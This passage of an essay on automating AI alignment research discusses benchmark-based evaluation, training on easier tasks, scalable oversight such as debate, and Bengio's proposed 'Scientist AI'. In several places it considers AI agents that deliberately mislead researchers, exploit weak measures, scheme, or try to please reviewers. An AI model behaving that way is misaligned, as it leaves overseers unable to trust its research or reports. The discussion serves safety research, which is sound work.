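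In a direct reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues say their own task is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) goes further and recommends giving such tasks even to untrusted agents, since anyone can check the result.

This answers the second premise for a single result, such as whether a training method reduced a model's score for deception, but it doesn't establish whether the benchmarks together show that a model is safe. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, agents that saw only one benchmark found methods that did little or nothing on others. Anthropic also drew this distinction when it announced the study, saying that benchmarks can quantify common failures but that the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging"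 to measure.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research. Benchmark design is often the hardest part of an experiment, and agents have no verifiable signal of progress on it. Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate experiments first, because these need much the same skills as research on making AI more capable, and concludes that better measures will then become more valuable. frmsaul also leaves people to decide which measures are worth optimising.

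This response would keep the plan in its early stage, with open methods and human-written measures. That limit is sensible while measures are as easy to exploit as those in the weak-to-strong study, but it also makes people the slowest part of the process. If agents on other projects are making AI more capable at full speed, a developer will be tempted to let agents write the alignment measures too.

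### Training on easier tasks

Agents could also learn from tasks that people can judge and then apply the same skills to tasks that people can't. Carlsmith describes physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can mark only the first two. Researchers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that the model will do well on level 3, provided that it isn't deliberately misleading them.

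Bowkis and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers can't detect this from the agent's performance on the real task, because they have no way to mark it.

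Models' good performance on writing is weak evidence here, although people often cite writing as a fuzzy skill that models have acquired. People can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly. A better test would use problems that are hard for most people but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data cutoff, and checking whether the agents reach the right conclusions.

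Leike thinks people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher, since it is in their own field. If agents lack research taste, they could repeat their most interesting results several times. Repetition would expose results that were due to luck, but not a mistake that every copy of the agent makes or one built into the measure. Carlsmith adds that reviewers usually know a human colleague is trying to do good research, but have less evidence that an AI is.

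### Reviewing research with the help of AI

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Other methods break a hard question into easier ones. These methods might catch many errors in individual papers, including some alien mistakes, because an AI reviewer may be able to predict where another AI will go wrong.

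They have more trouble with a safety assessment. One of its smaller questions might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to Agent N+1, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that existing methods don't specify how to combine correlated answers. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its steps, so that one bad step refutes it. The calculation above has no bad step, because each of the ten papers reports its own uncertainty correctly. The error appears only when someone multiplies the odds.

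Leike writes that Anthropic's work on scalable oversight focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. The best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers, so the methods had little to improve.

Researchers can at least test these methods. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measuring whether AI help lets people find them. Another option is to remove recent results in string theory from a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Carlsmith proposes that automated researchers run huge numbers of such experiments, so that success with empirical research helps make conceptual research safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for whole bodies of research, in which one team hides errors in a collection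 of papers and another tries to find them with AI assistance. They also suggest that agents could regularly condense a large body of work into a few new experiments that people have time to check.

Another hope is that people will notice shared errors while they still review the important results, and can then change the agents' instructions. This should work for errors that people can recognise once they see them, but the argument is about errors that people would see and not recognise.

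### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would weigh many theories at once instead of committing to the best one, so that its answers reflected its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could speed up research, including on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail for AI agents.

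Such a system is better suited to the problem of correlated evidence than an ordinary agent. In the example with ten papers, it would keep the theory that the shared assumption is false, update that theory's probability along with the others, and report a 9% chance of scheming instead of 0.01%. It would have no stake in getting a paper accepted, and if it worked as intended, it would not try to please its reviewers.

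But it could do this only if its hypothesis space included the theory that the assumption is false. Otherwise the space would be misspecified. A Scientist AI would therefore need to generate a very wide range of theories, and a generator built from a language model might produce the same narrow range as other models. It would also need reasonable prior probabilities. If it started with a 0.1% probability that the shared assumption is false, it would estimate only a 0.1% chance of scheming after reading the same ten papers.

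Removing goals and actions mainly guards against scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues had already set aside. Their concern about unnoticed errors still applies. Developers can check the system's probabilities on questions with known answers, but they would have to trust that its accuracy carries over to the question of whether a new AI is safe. The experiment with hidden errors would be useful here too. Researchers could give the system ten papers with the same planted flaw, without telling it that they share one, and see what probability it assigns to their conclusion.
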